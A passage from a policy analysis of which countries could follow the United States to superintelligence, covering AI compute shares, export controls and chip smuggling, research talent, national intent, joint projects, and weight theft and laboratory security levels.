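If superintelligence comes from scaling up AI models, or from automated researchers that need chips to run, most countries lack the hardware to follow. Of the AI compute sold since 2022, 72 per cent went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent or so.

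Epoch AI derived these shares from customs records and estimates of domestic production. The shares show where chips went but not who owns or uses them, and customs records do not reliably capture smuggled chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) instead counted known clusters and found about 75 per cent of their performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Cluster counts probably understate China's computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers in such data as a minimum because they cover only verified systems.

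Ownership is just as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

To compare different chips, researchers convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. The conversion ignores memory and software, which matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts worldwide chip sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. A ranking from Voronoi (2025) lists more than that for the United Arab Emirates alone, with over 23 million H100e from about 188,000 chips, which would make each chip more than 120 times as fast as an H100. The ranking presumably mixes planned data centres with existing ones.

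Epoch AI also keeps a directory of 99 large AI data centres. Its researchers read permits and company disclosures, and estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that the directory covered only 26 per cent of the world's AI compute in March 2026, and Globaïa's *The Build-out* notes that three of the 86 sites then listed were Chinese.

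Estimates of China's total therefore depend on indirect evidence. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that China had bought, smuggled, made and rented, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. A companion ChinaTalk article worked back from the amount of work Chinese AI systems do and got nearly the same number. This agreement is only weak support for the figure, because the second estimate assumes that 20 per cent of China's chips are in use at any moment. At 10 per cent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 per cent it would be 1.9 million. In a newer model, from ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, rented chips amount to about 1.2 million H100e, or a fifth of China's supply, which implies a total of around six million.

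### Who could host a large training run

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a training run uses 40 per cent of that speed, one chip does about 3 × 10²¹ operations in three months. At that rate, repeating Grok 4's training run would take the equivalent of about 160,000 H100s for three months.

The biggest sites are now much larger than that. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has 1.475 million H100e, and a site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, has just over a million. A million H100e would do about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months. That is six times the estimate for Grok 4 and a reasonable size for a frontier run at the end of 2026.

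No known site outside the United States could host one in that time. China has enough chips in total, but its government would have to take them from many companies and link distant data centres. The largest tracked site outside the United States is in Malaysia. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates its capacity as equivalent to 584,000 H100 chips. The site would need about five months.

A run a tenth that size needs 100,000 H100e. China and Malaysia could host one, and so could the Emirates and Britain if their new data centres opened on schedule in December. Spheron's *UK AI Growth Zones* cites Nvidia's plan for 120,000 Blackwell Ultra chips in Britain by the end of the year, which would be about 300,000 H100e. Spheron rents out chips and is repeating a supplier's announcement, so the date is somewhat doubtful. A few other rich countries probably have 100,000 H100e spread over several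 clouds.

A training run a hundredth the size would need 10,000 H100 equivalents and would still be larger than GPT-4's. One site in Norway has 51,000 H100 equivalents, and one in Melbourne has 46,000.

By 2028 many more countries should have large data centres, but the largest training runs will also need more computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected in late 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100e. The table gives rough judgements of how many countries could host a training run of each size and finish it within three months, whoever owns the chips.

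| Size of run | Chips needed, late 2026 | Countries | Chips needed, early 2028 | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 1 million H100e | 1, or 2 if China pools its chips | 2.5 million H100e | 1 to 3 |
| One tenth | 100,000 | 5 to 12 | 250,000 | 8 to 15 |
| One hundredth | 10,000 | 20 to 35 | 25,000 | 25 to 40 |

The United Arab Emirates could be the third country in 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects 253,000 H100 equivalents at a site in Abu Dhabi in December 2026 and about two million by early 2028, enough to complete a frontier training run in a little under four months. But the newest satellite image behind that projection, from November 2025, showed two unfinished buildings and no clear sign of more.

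Saudi Arabia's plans are less advanced. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reports that Elon Musk's xAI and Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, announced the data centre in November 2025. With as many chips per megawatt as in Epoch AI's figures for Abu Dhabi, it would have between 600,000 and a million H100e. Semafor's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* describes a 100-megawatt site due in late 2027 for around $1 billion. Based on the Abu Dhabi figures, a site that size would cost nearly four times as much, so the $1 billion probably excludes the chips.

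India, South Korea and Japan could each host the one-tenth run in 2028 by building one new site of about a quarter of a gigawatt. Japan has the money, since it and the Emirates together account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed government-backed investment in national AI, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*.

The European Union is spreading its chips across many sites. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) describes a planned network of 19 "AI Factories" with up to 25,000 H100e each, and five larger clusters with about 100,000 each. France is an obvious candidate to host one of the larger clusters, but 100,000 H100e would be only 4 per cent of a frontier run in 2028. France would stay in the bottom row of the table unless it also had private data centres.

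### Chips on a country's soil and chips it controls

Hosting a data centre does not give a government the use of it. At the Malaysian site, for example, Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips, and ChinaTalk thinks the tenants are Chinese. Malaysia could switch the site off, but it has no known developer that could use it for a frontier model.

The Abu Dhabi site is a clearer case. The Emirati company G42 is building it and probably owns the chips, while OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI*. If an American company announced a superintelligence in early 2028 and the Emirati government seized the site with all two million H100e in working order, the government could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about a week, or do 6 × 10²⁷ operations in three months.

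If the Emirates seized the data centre, they would have the building and the chips but little else. OpenAI could delete its weights and lock its accounts before soldiers reached the control room, and many of the engineers would leave. The United States could stop selling replacement parts and new chips. The seized chips would still work for some time, but the world's stock of AI compute is growing about 2.6-fold a year, so their share of it would fall by 85 per cent within two years. The Emirates might be able to complete one large training run, if someone there knew what to train.

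The United States can also limit how much computing power could be seized. Reported export agreements allow G42, Oracle or both to acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A year's quota of Blackwell Ultra chips would provide about 250,000 H100e, almost exactly the capacity of the site's first stage. Reaching two million H100e by early 2028 would require a larger quota or much more powerful chips.

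The American government is in a far stronger position, because most of the world's AI chips are on its territory and belong to companies subject to its laws. Most AI compute goes to users other than the frontier labs (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*), so a government could enlarge its leading project several-fold by redirecting existing chips to it. China could do the same with the chips it has at home, but not with the ones its companies rent abroad.

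### Why newcomers have to buy their chips

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands supplies, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*. Each AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside it. HBM comes mainly from South Korea. TSMC joins the processor and memory in a separate packaging step, which needs its own factories.

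A country that wants to be independent would have to reproduce all of this, which is surely impossible within the five-year window without help from superintelligence. Money and electricity are easier to obtain. Colossus 2 can draw over 1,200 megawatts, and the 99 sites in Epoch AI's directory have a combined capacity of about 20 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Power needs on this scale favour countries such as the Gulf states, which have energy and capital but must buy their chips abroad.

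China has gone furthest towards supplying its own AI chips, but it is still far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. One of China's largest known data centres has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, about an eighteenth as much as Colossus 2.

Memory is the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* finds that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has enough capacity to make millions of Huawei's processors, but these are of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two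 2028 figures gives a roughly hundredfold gap in total compute, so Huawei's output could fall to 1 per cent of Nvidia's even as Chinese memory factories expand.

Chinese chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips whenever they can get them. Developers can manage without Western chips, though doing so has drawbacks. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

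### Export controls, smuggling and rented chips

American policy towards China loosened and then tightened during 2026. In January the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to export Nvidia's H200, an improved H100, and began to judge them case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

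In May the bureau confirmed that Chinese-owned firms need licences for advanced chips wherever the firms are located, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But a Chinese company could still rent chips that belonged to someone else.

A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close this loophole. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a small amount of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in BIS's own unit, which ChinaTalk converts to about 760 H100s. In three months, that many chips could do about a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4.

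The rule also applies to many countries other than China. Exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or the United Arab Emirates now requires a licence, except for some American-linked or preapproved buyers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Several of the countries most likely to host large data centres by 2028 therefore need American consent to expand. The rule also formally removed a control on exporting model weights that was part of an earlier policy the government had already said it would not enforce.

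ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10% of China's rented compute the rule blocks, the growth of China's frontier compute will be delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Blocking half would delay it by five or six months. But the rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, probably rents most of the capacity at the two largest sites in Malaysia, and it could seek the exemption by saying that it uses the chips to recommend videos.

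Smuggling is a second way around the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total. The estimate draws largely on indictments and news reports and excludes rented chips. Trade data also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

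ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories could only have obtained these chips by renting or smuggling them. A smaller country might obtain a few thousand chips the same way, but smuggling enough for a frontier training run would be much harder to hide.

### Whether ingenuity can replace chips

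China's leading developers have stayed within months of the frontier with perhaps a tenth of the compute, so a shortage of chips does not rule a country out. But Epoch AI concluded in an April 2026 essay that these developers probably cannot fully make up for the shortage.

Countries with less computing power could try to invent better methods than their richer rivals. Scarcity encourages them to take risks on ideas that save compute, as DeepSeek has done. But testing ideas takes compute too, and modern language models and reasoning models came from companies with plenty of chips. American companies can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices.

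Imitation is cheaper, but it works in both directions. Leading laboratories read the papers of poorer ones and hire their staff.

Distillation helps followers most. About four billion tokens (pieces of text, each a little shorter than a word) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But smaller distilled models perform worse. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, while distilled models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion weights scored 62.1 and 33.8 per cent. Epoch AI expects distilled models to do worse outside the tests their makers had in mind, and thinks followers would still need their own large-scale reinforcement learning.

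Epoch AI calls its evidence limited and does not rule out a different result. The savings from distillation vary enormously between tests, and another advance like reasoning models could favor whoever adopts it fastest. The compute gap might also shrink through smuggled chips, rented chips or better Chinese chips, though Epoch AI thought this unlikely within two or three years. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute may never take the lead, but the lag formula implies that it could still repeat the leader's result a year later and so count as a follower.

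### How many copies a country could run

Today's models give a rough idea of how many chips a follower would need to run stolen or shared weights. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes of memory. A Blackwell Ultra chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read 8 terabytes a second, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). A server with eight of these chips has about 2.3 terabytes, enough to hold Kimi K3.

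After the model is loaded, the server has 0.8 terabytes of memory left. If each agent (a copy of the model working on its own task) needs 10 gigabytes to keep track of its task, the server can run 80 agents at once, or ten per chip. To produce one token for every agent, the chips have to read nearly everything in memory, which takes about 0.036 seconds, so each agent can produce about 28 tokens a second.

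Real systems are slower. When Epoch AI tested Kimi K3, the chips delivered about half of what its index of inference performance predicted, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on the index. At half speed each agent would produce 14 tokens a second, or roughly ten words, which is still faster than a person can write.

The table treats every stock as if it consisted of Blackwell Ultra chips. The last column assumes a model ten times as large whose agents each need ten times as much memory.

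| Stock of chips | H100e | Agents at today's model size | Agents if the model is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One EU AI Factory | 25,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Abu Dhabi site, first stage | 253,000 | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.475 million | 5.8 million | 580,000 |
| United States, early 2026 | About 14 million | 57 million | 5.7 million |

A modest data centre might be enough for a small country if superintelligence turned out no larger than Kimi K3, because a hundred thousand tireless experts would transform such a country. But superintelligence could easily be larger, or need to think for much longer. If each useful step took a thousand times as many tokens, an AI Factory's 100,000 agents would do the work of 100. The leader's advantage in numbers would be the same whatever the model's size, and it would matter most in contests such as automated research or cyberwarfare,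 where the side with more workers can get further ahead.

China's reliance on older chips widens that advantage. Nvidia's newest Blackwell systems score eight times as high as an H200 on Epoch AI's index for agents working with long documents, although the difference in peak speed is much smaller. By mid-2026 Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak compute but 73 per cent of its capacity to run such agents. China cannot legally import them, so its share of the world's potential AI workforce is probably below its 10 per cent share of compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run these agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a follower that stole the weights but could buy no more chips would lose more than three-quarters of its share of the world's AI workers in a year.

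## Which countries have the people, the firms and the intent

A follower also needs people who can turn chips and a method into a working system, an organisation that employs them, and a government or investor willing to pay. Several groups have tried to count AI talent by country, but their rankings differ because they count different people.

### Where AI researchers train and work

China leads in counts of conference authors. The think tank Carnegie China studied 10,280 researchers, about 40 per cent of the authors with papers at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that 40.6 per cent of them worked in China, up from 27.1 per cent in 2022, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent. According to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026),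 57 per cent of the sample earned their first degree in China, and 69 per cent of those graduates worked there. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites The Economist's figures for the same conference, which put about 37 per cent of top researchers in China.

These counts probably overstate China's ability to build frontier models. They give full weight to a doctoral student in Beijing with one accepted paper and omit engineers who run training at American companies but don't publish. City AM reports that nearly half of China's researchers are still in education, compared with about 30 per cent in the West.

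Most Chinese researchers who had already moved to the United States have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had left for Chinese ones. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot. Moonshot had the best Chinese model in late 2026, so a single returnee can evidently matter more than a large change in the number who return.

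Stanford HAI uses a broader count from the data company Zeki, which identifies people through their papers, datasets and models. It covers 21 countries but leaves out China and Russia. Zeki counted 220,520 people in the United States in 2025, followed by 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany, 34,370 in Britain and 31,450 in Canada. South Korea had only 5,960 but produced more notable models that year than India, Germany, Britain or Canada, so a large research population does not guarantee a strong laboratory.

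### The fall in moves to the United States

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 per cent since 2017, and 80 per cent in the last year. But its chart shows arrivals minus departures, so part of the fall may come from more people leaving. The average net gain fell from about 325 people a month at its peak in 2022 to 26 in 2025.

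The United States therefore still gained about 310 people in 2025, on top of its existing 220,520. Even a complete halt in arrivals would barely reduce its workforce within a year, though it could matter over five years. The 2025 figure is uncertain because people often update their online profiles late, as Stanford HAI explains in its appendix. Some of the fall reflects a wider slowdown, since BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) finds that international moves by people with PhDs fell 19 per cent in a year.

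Some of the wider AI workforce is moving to Europe and the United Arab Emirates. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) uses public profiles and job data to track 1.6 million technical professionals, grouped by how deeply they work on AI itself, and finds that more of them move from the United States to Europe than the other way. The National's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026) cites LinkedIn data in which the Emirates gained 4.4 AI professionals per 10,000 members in 2025, compared with 1.22 for the United States. That measure favours small countries, and many of these professionals apply existing models instead of building new ones.

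The data for France show how unreliable such figures can be. Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* uses Interface's data to report that France lost 45 per cent of its AI researchers and engineers in 2025, while Italy gained 117 per cent. *From Silicon Valley to the Seine* (2026), by Revelio Labs, which supplied Interface's data, puts France among the biggest gainers of American tech workers. Stanford's figures imply that France gained about one person. Losing nearly half the workforce in a year would surely have closed laboratories, so a change in how jobs are classified seems more likely.

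### How few people a project needs

Important AI advances have often come from small groups. Author lists give a rough measure of a group's size, although they omit some engineers and include people who contributed only briefly.

| Project | Named authors |
|---|---|
| The Transformer, 2017 | 8 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 31 |
| AlphaFold 2, 2021 | 34 |
| OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3, 2022 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Over 3,000 |
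| DeepSeek's seven main papers, to April 2026 | 356 in total, 31 on all seven |

Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution (2026) found that DeepSeek's pool of authors grew from 223 to 356 in a year, while the core team stayed at 31. Of the 271 authors with known careers, 53.5 per cent had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, including ten of the core team. A country can therefore train many of its own frontier researchers, at least if it has universities on China's scale.

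Small countries have enough AI researchers by number, but few people outside the leading companies have the necessary experience of very large training runs. A team of 356 would be about 7 per cent of Israel's AI authors and inventors in the Stanford data, and 12 per cent of the Emirates'. High salaries could fill some gaps. Paying 31 people $10 million a year each would cost $310 million a year, less than a tenth of the price of a 100-megawatt data centre with its chips. But candidates might refuse to move to a country that could not promise them chips.

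How much a shortage of talent matters depends on the breakthrough. Eight people could be enough for an idea that needs little compute, which would put superintelligence within reach of dozens of countries. A breakthrough that relies on scale needs hundreds of engineers to keep a huge cluster working, as the Gemini list suggests. If the breakthrough is automated AI research, a follower with a copy of the system would need few researchers of its own.

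### The possible followers

The table gives a rough judgement for each country. The last column gives the route by which the country might reach superintelligence sooner than most forecasters expect.

| Country | Strongest laboratory | What it mainly lacks | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Moonshot | Advanced chips | A new idea, or theft |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, American-owned | A frontier company under its own control | A new idea |
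| France | Mistral | Capital and chips | A new idea |
| South Korea | LG AI Research | Senior researchers and large clusters | An ally's help, in return for memory chips |
| Japan | Sakana AI | Researchers | Purchase |
| Israel | AI21 Labs | Chips and capital | A new idea, or theft |
| Canada | Cohere | Independence from the United States | A new idea |
| India | Sarvam AI | A strong laboratory | Returning engineers |
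| Russia | Sber | Chips and researchers | Theft |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute | Experienced researchers | Seizure of hosted chips |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain | Experienced researchers | Purchase of a whole team |

**China** is the only country here with several laboratories within a year of the frontier. It relies almost entirely on its own people. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Beijing can also stop some experts from leaving, because new rules allow exit bans on citizens who break its export controls, according to InfoCom. If the breakthrough took little compute, China might well make it first and take the lead.

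**The United Kingdom** has the best laboratory on the list, DeepMind, but does not control it. Stanford HAI counts about $1.6 billion in British government contracts for AI from 2013 to 2024, which is not enough to pay for one 100-megawatt site with its chips. The country's best chance is a new company with a different method, such as Ineffable Intelligence, a London company building AI that learns from its own experience. Its founder, David Silver, led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

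**France** has Mistral, which was about eight months behind the American frontier in 2025. It also has AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, started in Paris after leaving Meta in 2025. LeCun has long argued that language models are a dead end, and his company gives France an alternative if he is right. France also has nuclear weapons, so it would be dangerous for a rival to stop a French project by force.

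**South Korea** depends heavily on one firm, LG AI Research, which made four notable models in 2025, as many as DeepSeek, by Stanford HAI's count. Most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea, so its government could bargain for a copy of an American superintelligence, much as the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could.

**Japan** has about five AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States. It has money, and SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors, but SoftBank's shares don't give it OpenAI's model weights, so Japan would still need Washington's consent to buy a copy.

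**Israel**, a country of ten million people, ranks seventh in the world for AI researchers and engineers in Interface's count. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has an office in Tel Aviv. If the key idea came from a small group there, people who understood it could already be in Israel. Israel's intelligence services are also capable enough that they could plausibly steal the idea.

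**Canada** has more AI authors and inventors per person than the United States, and much of the early work on deep learning came from Toronto and Montreal. But it lost about 85 more of these researchers than it gained in 2025. A Canadian university could make the key breakthrough, but an American company would probably hire the researchers before anyone in Canada had built anything with it.

**India** trains over 16 per cent of the world's AI workforce, and Bengaluru alone has more than 207,000 AI professionals, according to Interface. Few of them work on frontier models in India. About 19 per cent of India's top AI authors and inventors have a PhD, compared with 42 per cent in the United States. Indian engineers at American laboratories are a more promising source of frontier expertise, particularly if stricter visa rules force them to return.

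**Russia** lost many technical workers after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and sanctions limit its access to chips. It is unlikely to build the system itself, but it could plausibly steal the weights. With a few thousand smuggled chips, it could then run some copies, protected by its nuclear weapons, though perhaps too few to count as running the system at scale.

**The United Arab Emirates** may soon host enough foreign-owned chips for a large training run, and it has 3,090 people in Stanford's count. If the government seized the chips, it would still need people who have recently trained frontier models. It would have to recruit them in advance, which might alert Washington.

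**Saudi Arabia** is in a similar position but has fewer chips. It had a net gain of about 37 AI authors and inventors in 2025, more than the Emirates' 31 but too few to change its prospects. Buying a struggling foreign laboratory along with its staff would be much quicker than recruiting one person at a time.

Germany is not in the table because it has no company near the frontier, although it has more AI researchers than any country listed except China and India. If the breakthrough needed few chips, Germany could unexpectedly reach superintelligence soon afterward.

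### Whether Beijing is aiming at superintelligence

China's central government has mostly emphasised the use of AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that development should be strongly oriented towards applications. The "AI Plus" plan that followed in August aims for AI devices and agents to reach over 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but sets no target for general AI. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 Chinese regulators told large companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. If the government had thought superintelligence was close, it would probably have wanted them to buy as many chips as they could.

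Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal, with AGI as a step on the way. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The Politburo called for attention to general AI in April 2023, and the city of Beijing adopted measures to promote it the following month.

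Companies' talk of AGI is weaker evidence of intent than their spending, because such talk helps them raise money and recruit. Adoption of AI also helps frontier research, because customers provide data and revenue for chips. On balance, Beijing supports companies that would like to build superintelligence, but it does not seem to be running a crash programme for it.

A government's current priorities may matter little after a breakthrough. Stalin gave the Soviet bomb project limited resources during the war, then made it a top priority within weeks of Hiroshima. If the United States announced a superintelligence, China would almost certainly respond the same way, pooling its companies' chips and assigning their best people to one project. China's current intentions matter most if the United States keeps the breakthrough secret, because secrecy would delay that response.

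South Korea's ambitions are more modest. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build national models and set a goal of at least 95 per cent of the performance of leading foreign ones. It planned to drop the weaker teams in stages and concentrate public support on the rest. The target is to follow the leading countries closely, and the government wants the models mainly for public services and industry. President Lee Jae-myung has also promised to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. That goal does not require superintelligence, but pursuing it would give the country a team and some chips to redirect if its aims changed.

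### Joint projects

Countries that could not build superintelligence alone might do it together. The eight EU members in Stanford's data have about 120,500 AI authors and inventors. Adding Britain, Switzerland, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia brings the total to 223,000, slightly more than the United States has. Chips would be the harder problem, because American companies own much of the computing power in these countries.

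European leaders have begun to take artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously. In a 2025 speech quoted by Negele and colleagues, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. Negele and colleagues still judge EU strategies too small and too poorly integrated for that prospect. Their main recommendation is that von der Leyen commission a report on preparing for AGI, which suggests that Europe is far from a joint project to build it.

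A new alliance would also lose time arguing over the site, the leadership and each member's share of the cost. The members of ITER, an international fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006, and the reactor was still unfinished twenty years later. A European superintelligence project that began only after the breakthrough would probably miss the one-year window, and might miss the five-year window if the breakthrough required a huge new cluster. An existing company such as Mistral could move faster if several governments gave it money and chips.

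The number of countries a successful joint project would add depends on who controls the system. Suppose France, Germany and the Netherlands build one, keep the weights at a single site near Paris and agree that nobody may run it without the consent of all three. No member has reached superintelligence by the strict definition, because each needs the others' permission, so it makes sense to count the group as one arrival. France could later become an arrival on its own by taking over the site. If each member instead had a complete copy and enough chips to run it, all three would arrive on the same day.

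If the EU gave working copies to all 27 members, counting each country separately would add 27 to the total even though only one project had succeeded. For questions about the balance of power, it is better to count the project once and note how many members could leave and still have a working system. An allied project led by the United States would probably keep the weights on American servers, so it would add no countries beyond the United States.

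## Secrecy, espionage and learning from a rival's model

A country left out of every joint project can still get some of what it needs from the leader without permission. Five things can leak: news of the breakthrough, the method, the training code, the weights and the model's outputs. The table gives rough estimates of how much time each would save a follower.

| What leaks | Time saved | What the follower still needs |
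|---|---|---|
| The news | About six months | A method, data, engineers and chips |
| The method | Most of the lag if it needs few chips, one to two years if it is worth ten times as much compute | Data, engineers, chips and time for a training run |
| The training code | Two weeks for a strong laboratory, two months for a weak one | Data, chips and engineers who can adapt the code |
| The weights | Nearly all of the lag | Enough chips to run many copies |
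| The outputs | Six to 12 months | A model to train, chips and further training of its own |

The figure for the news is Cottier's guess about Google and DeepMind after GPT-3. The figures for code are from the same period. If OpenAI had published its training code for GPT-3, Meta might have finished its copy two weeks sooner, and EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time volunteers, might have finished a smaller model of the same kind two months sooner. Code saves so little time because each developer arranges its chips differently and has to fit its software to that arrangement.

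*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), compares stolen weights with stolen methods. A thief can run stolen weights immediately and study them to learn some of the methods behind them. A stolen method can't be run, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to make a chatbot more helpful. Someone who stole the technique before its inventors published it could have used it to improve each new chatbot they trained.

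Stolen weights would therefore help a country enter the one-year count more than a stolen method would, but the method would be more useful for staying close to the leader later. A thief without enough chips could also sell the method to a richer country, so a theft may benefit a country that didn't commit it.

### Known thefts and changes of job

In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A jury convicted the engineer in January 2026. The stolen files mostly described Google's chips and the software that links them. They would help a follower build a data centre but would not give it a model.

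The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

Public cases probably understate the problem, since a company may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told the podcast host Rodriguez in September 2025 that security staff at AI companies assume the Chinese government already has access and that "if they really wanted something, they could take it". His account is second-hand, but it fits what outside experts think of the companies' defences.

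Much knowledge also spreads legally. Epoch AI notes that researchers often move from laboratories with more compute to ones with less, for example from OpenAI to Mistral in France. They cannot take the code, but they remember which experiments worked.

### How well laboratories protect weights and methods

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for model weights in a 2024 RAND report that other researchers now use as a standard.

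| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of those states |

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 assessment, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, puts most of them between levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Both are informed guesses, because companies do not publish their levels.

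Nobody seems close to security level 5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* finds that even the best current practice falls short of it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, only in May 2026. The standard is meant to stop institutions whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

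A superintelligence would surely be a top priority for every capable intelligence service. If a company at level 3 built one, China could probably steal the weights. Russia or Israel might too, but only China already has the chips to run a copy at scale, so theft is most likely to add China to the count.

Methods are harder to protect than weights because a company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, while its methods are also in documents, messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who thought that even fairly weak adversaries could exploit human weaknesses such as careless conversation. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short. Participants pointed out that someone could give away the central idea of the Transformer while chatting at a party.

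Under the strictest protection, researchers would work only in isolated buildings, accept limits on travel and perhaps sleep on site. Nobody could work on more than one of the most secret topics, although AI research often depends on combining ideas from several. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these arrangements to take years to set up and to need government help. A company surprised by its own breakthrough would therefore have to guard it with the security it already had.

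### What distillation transfers

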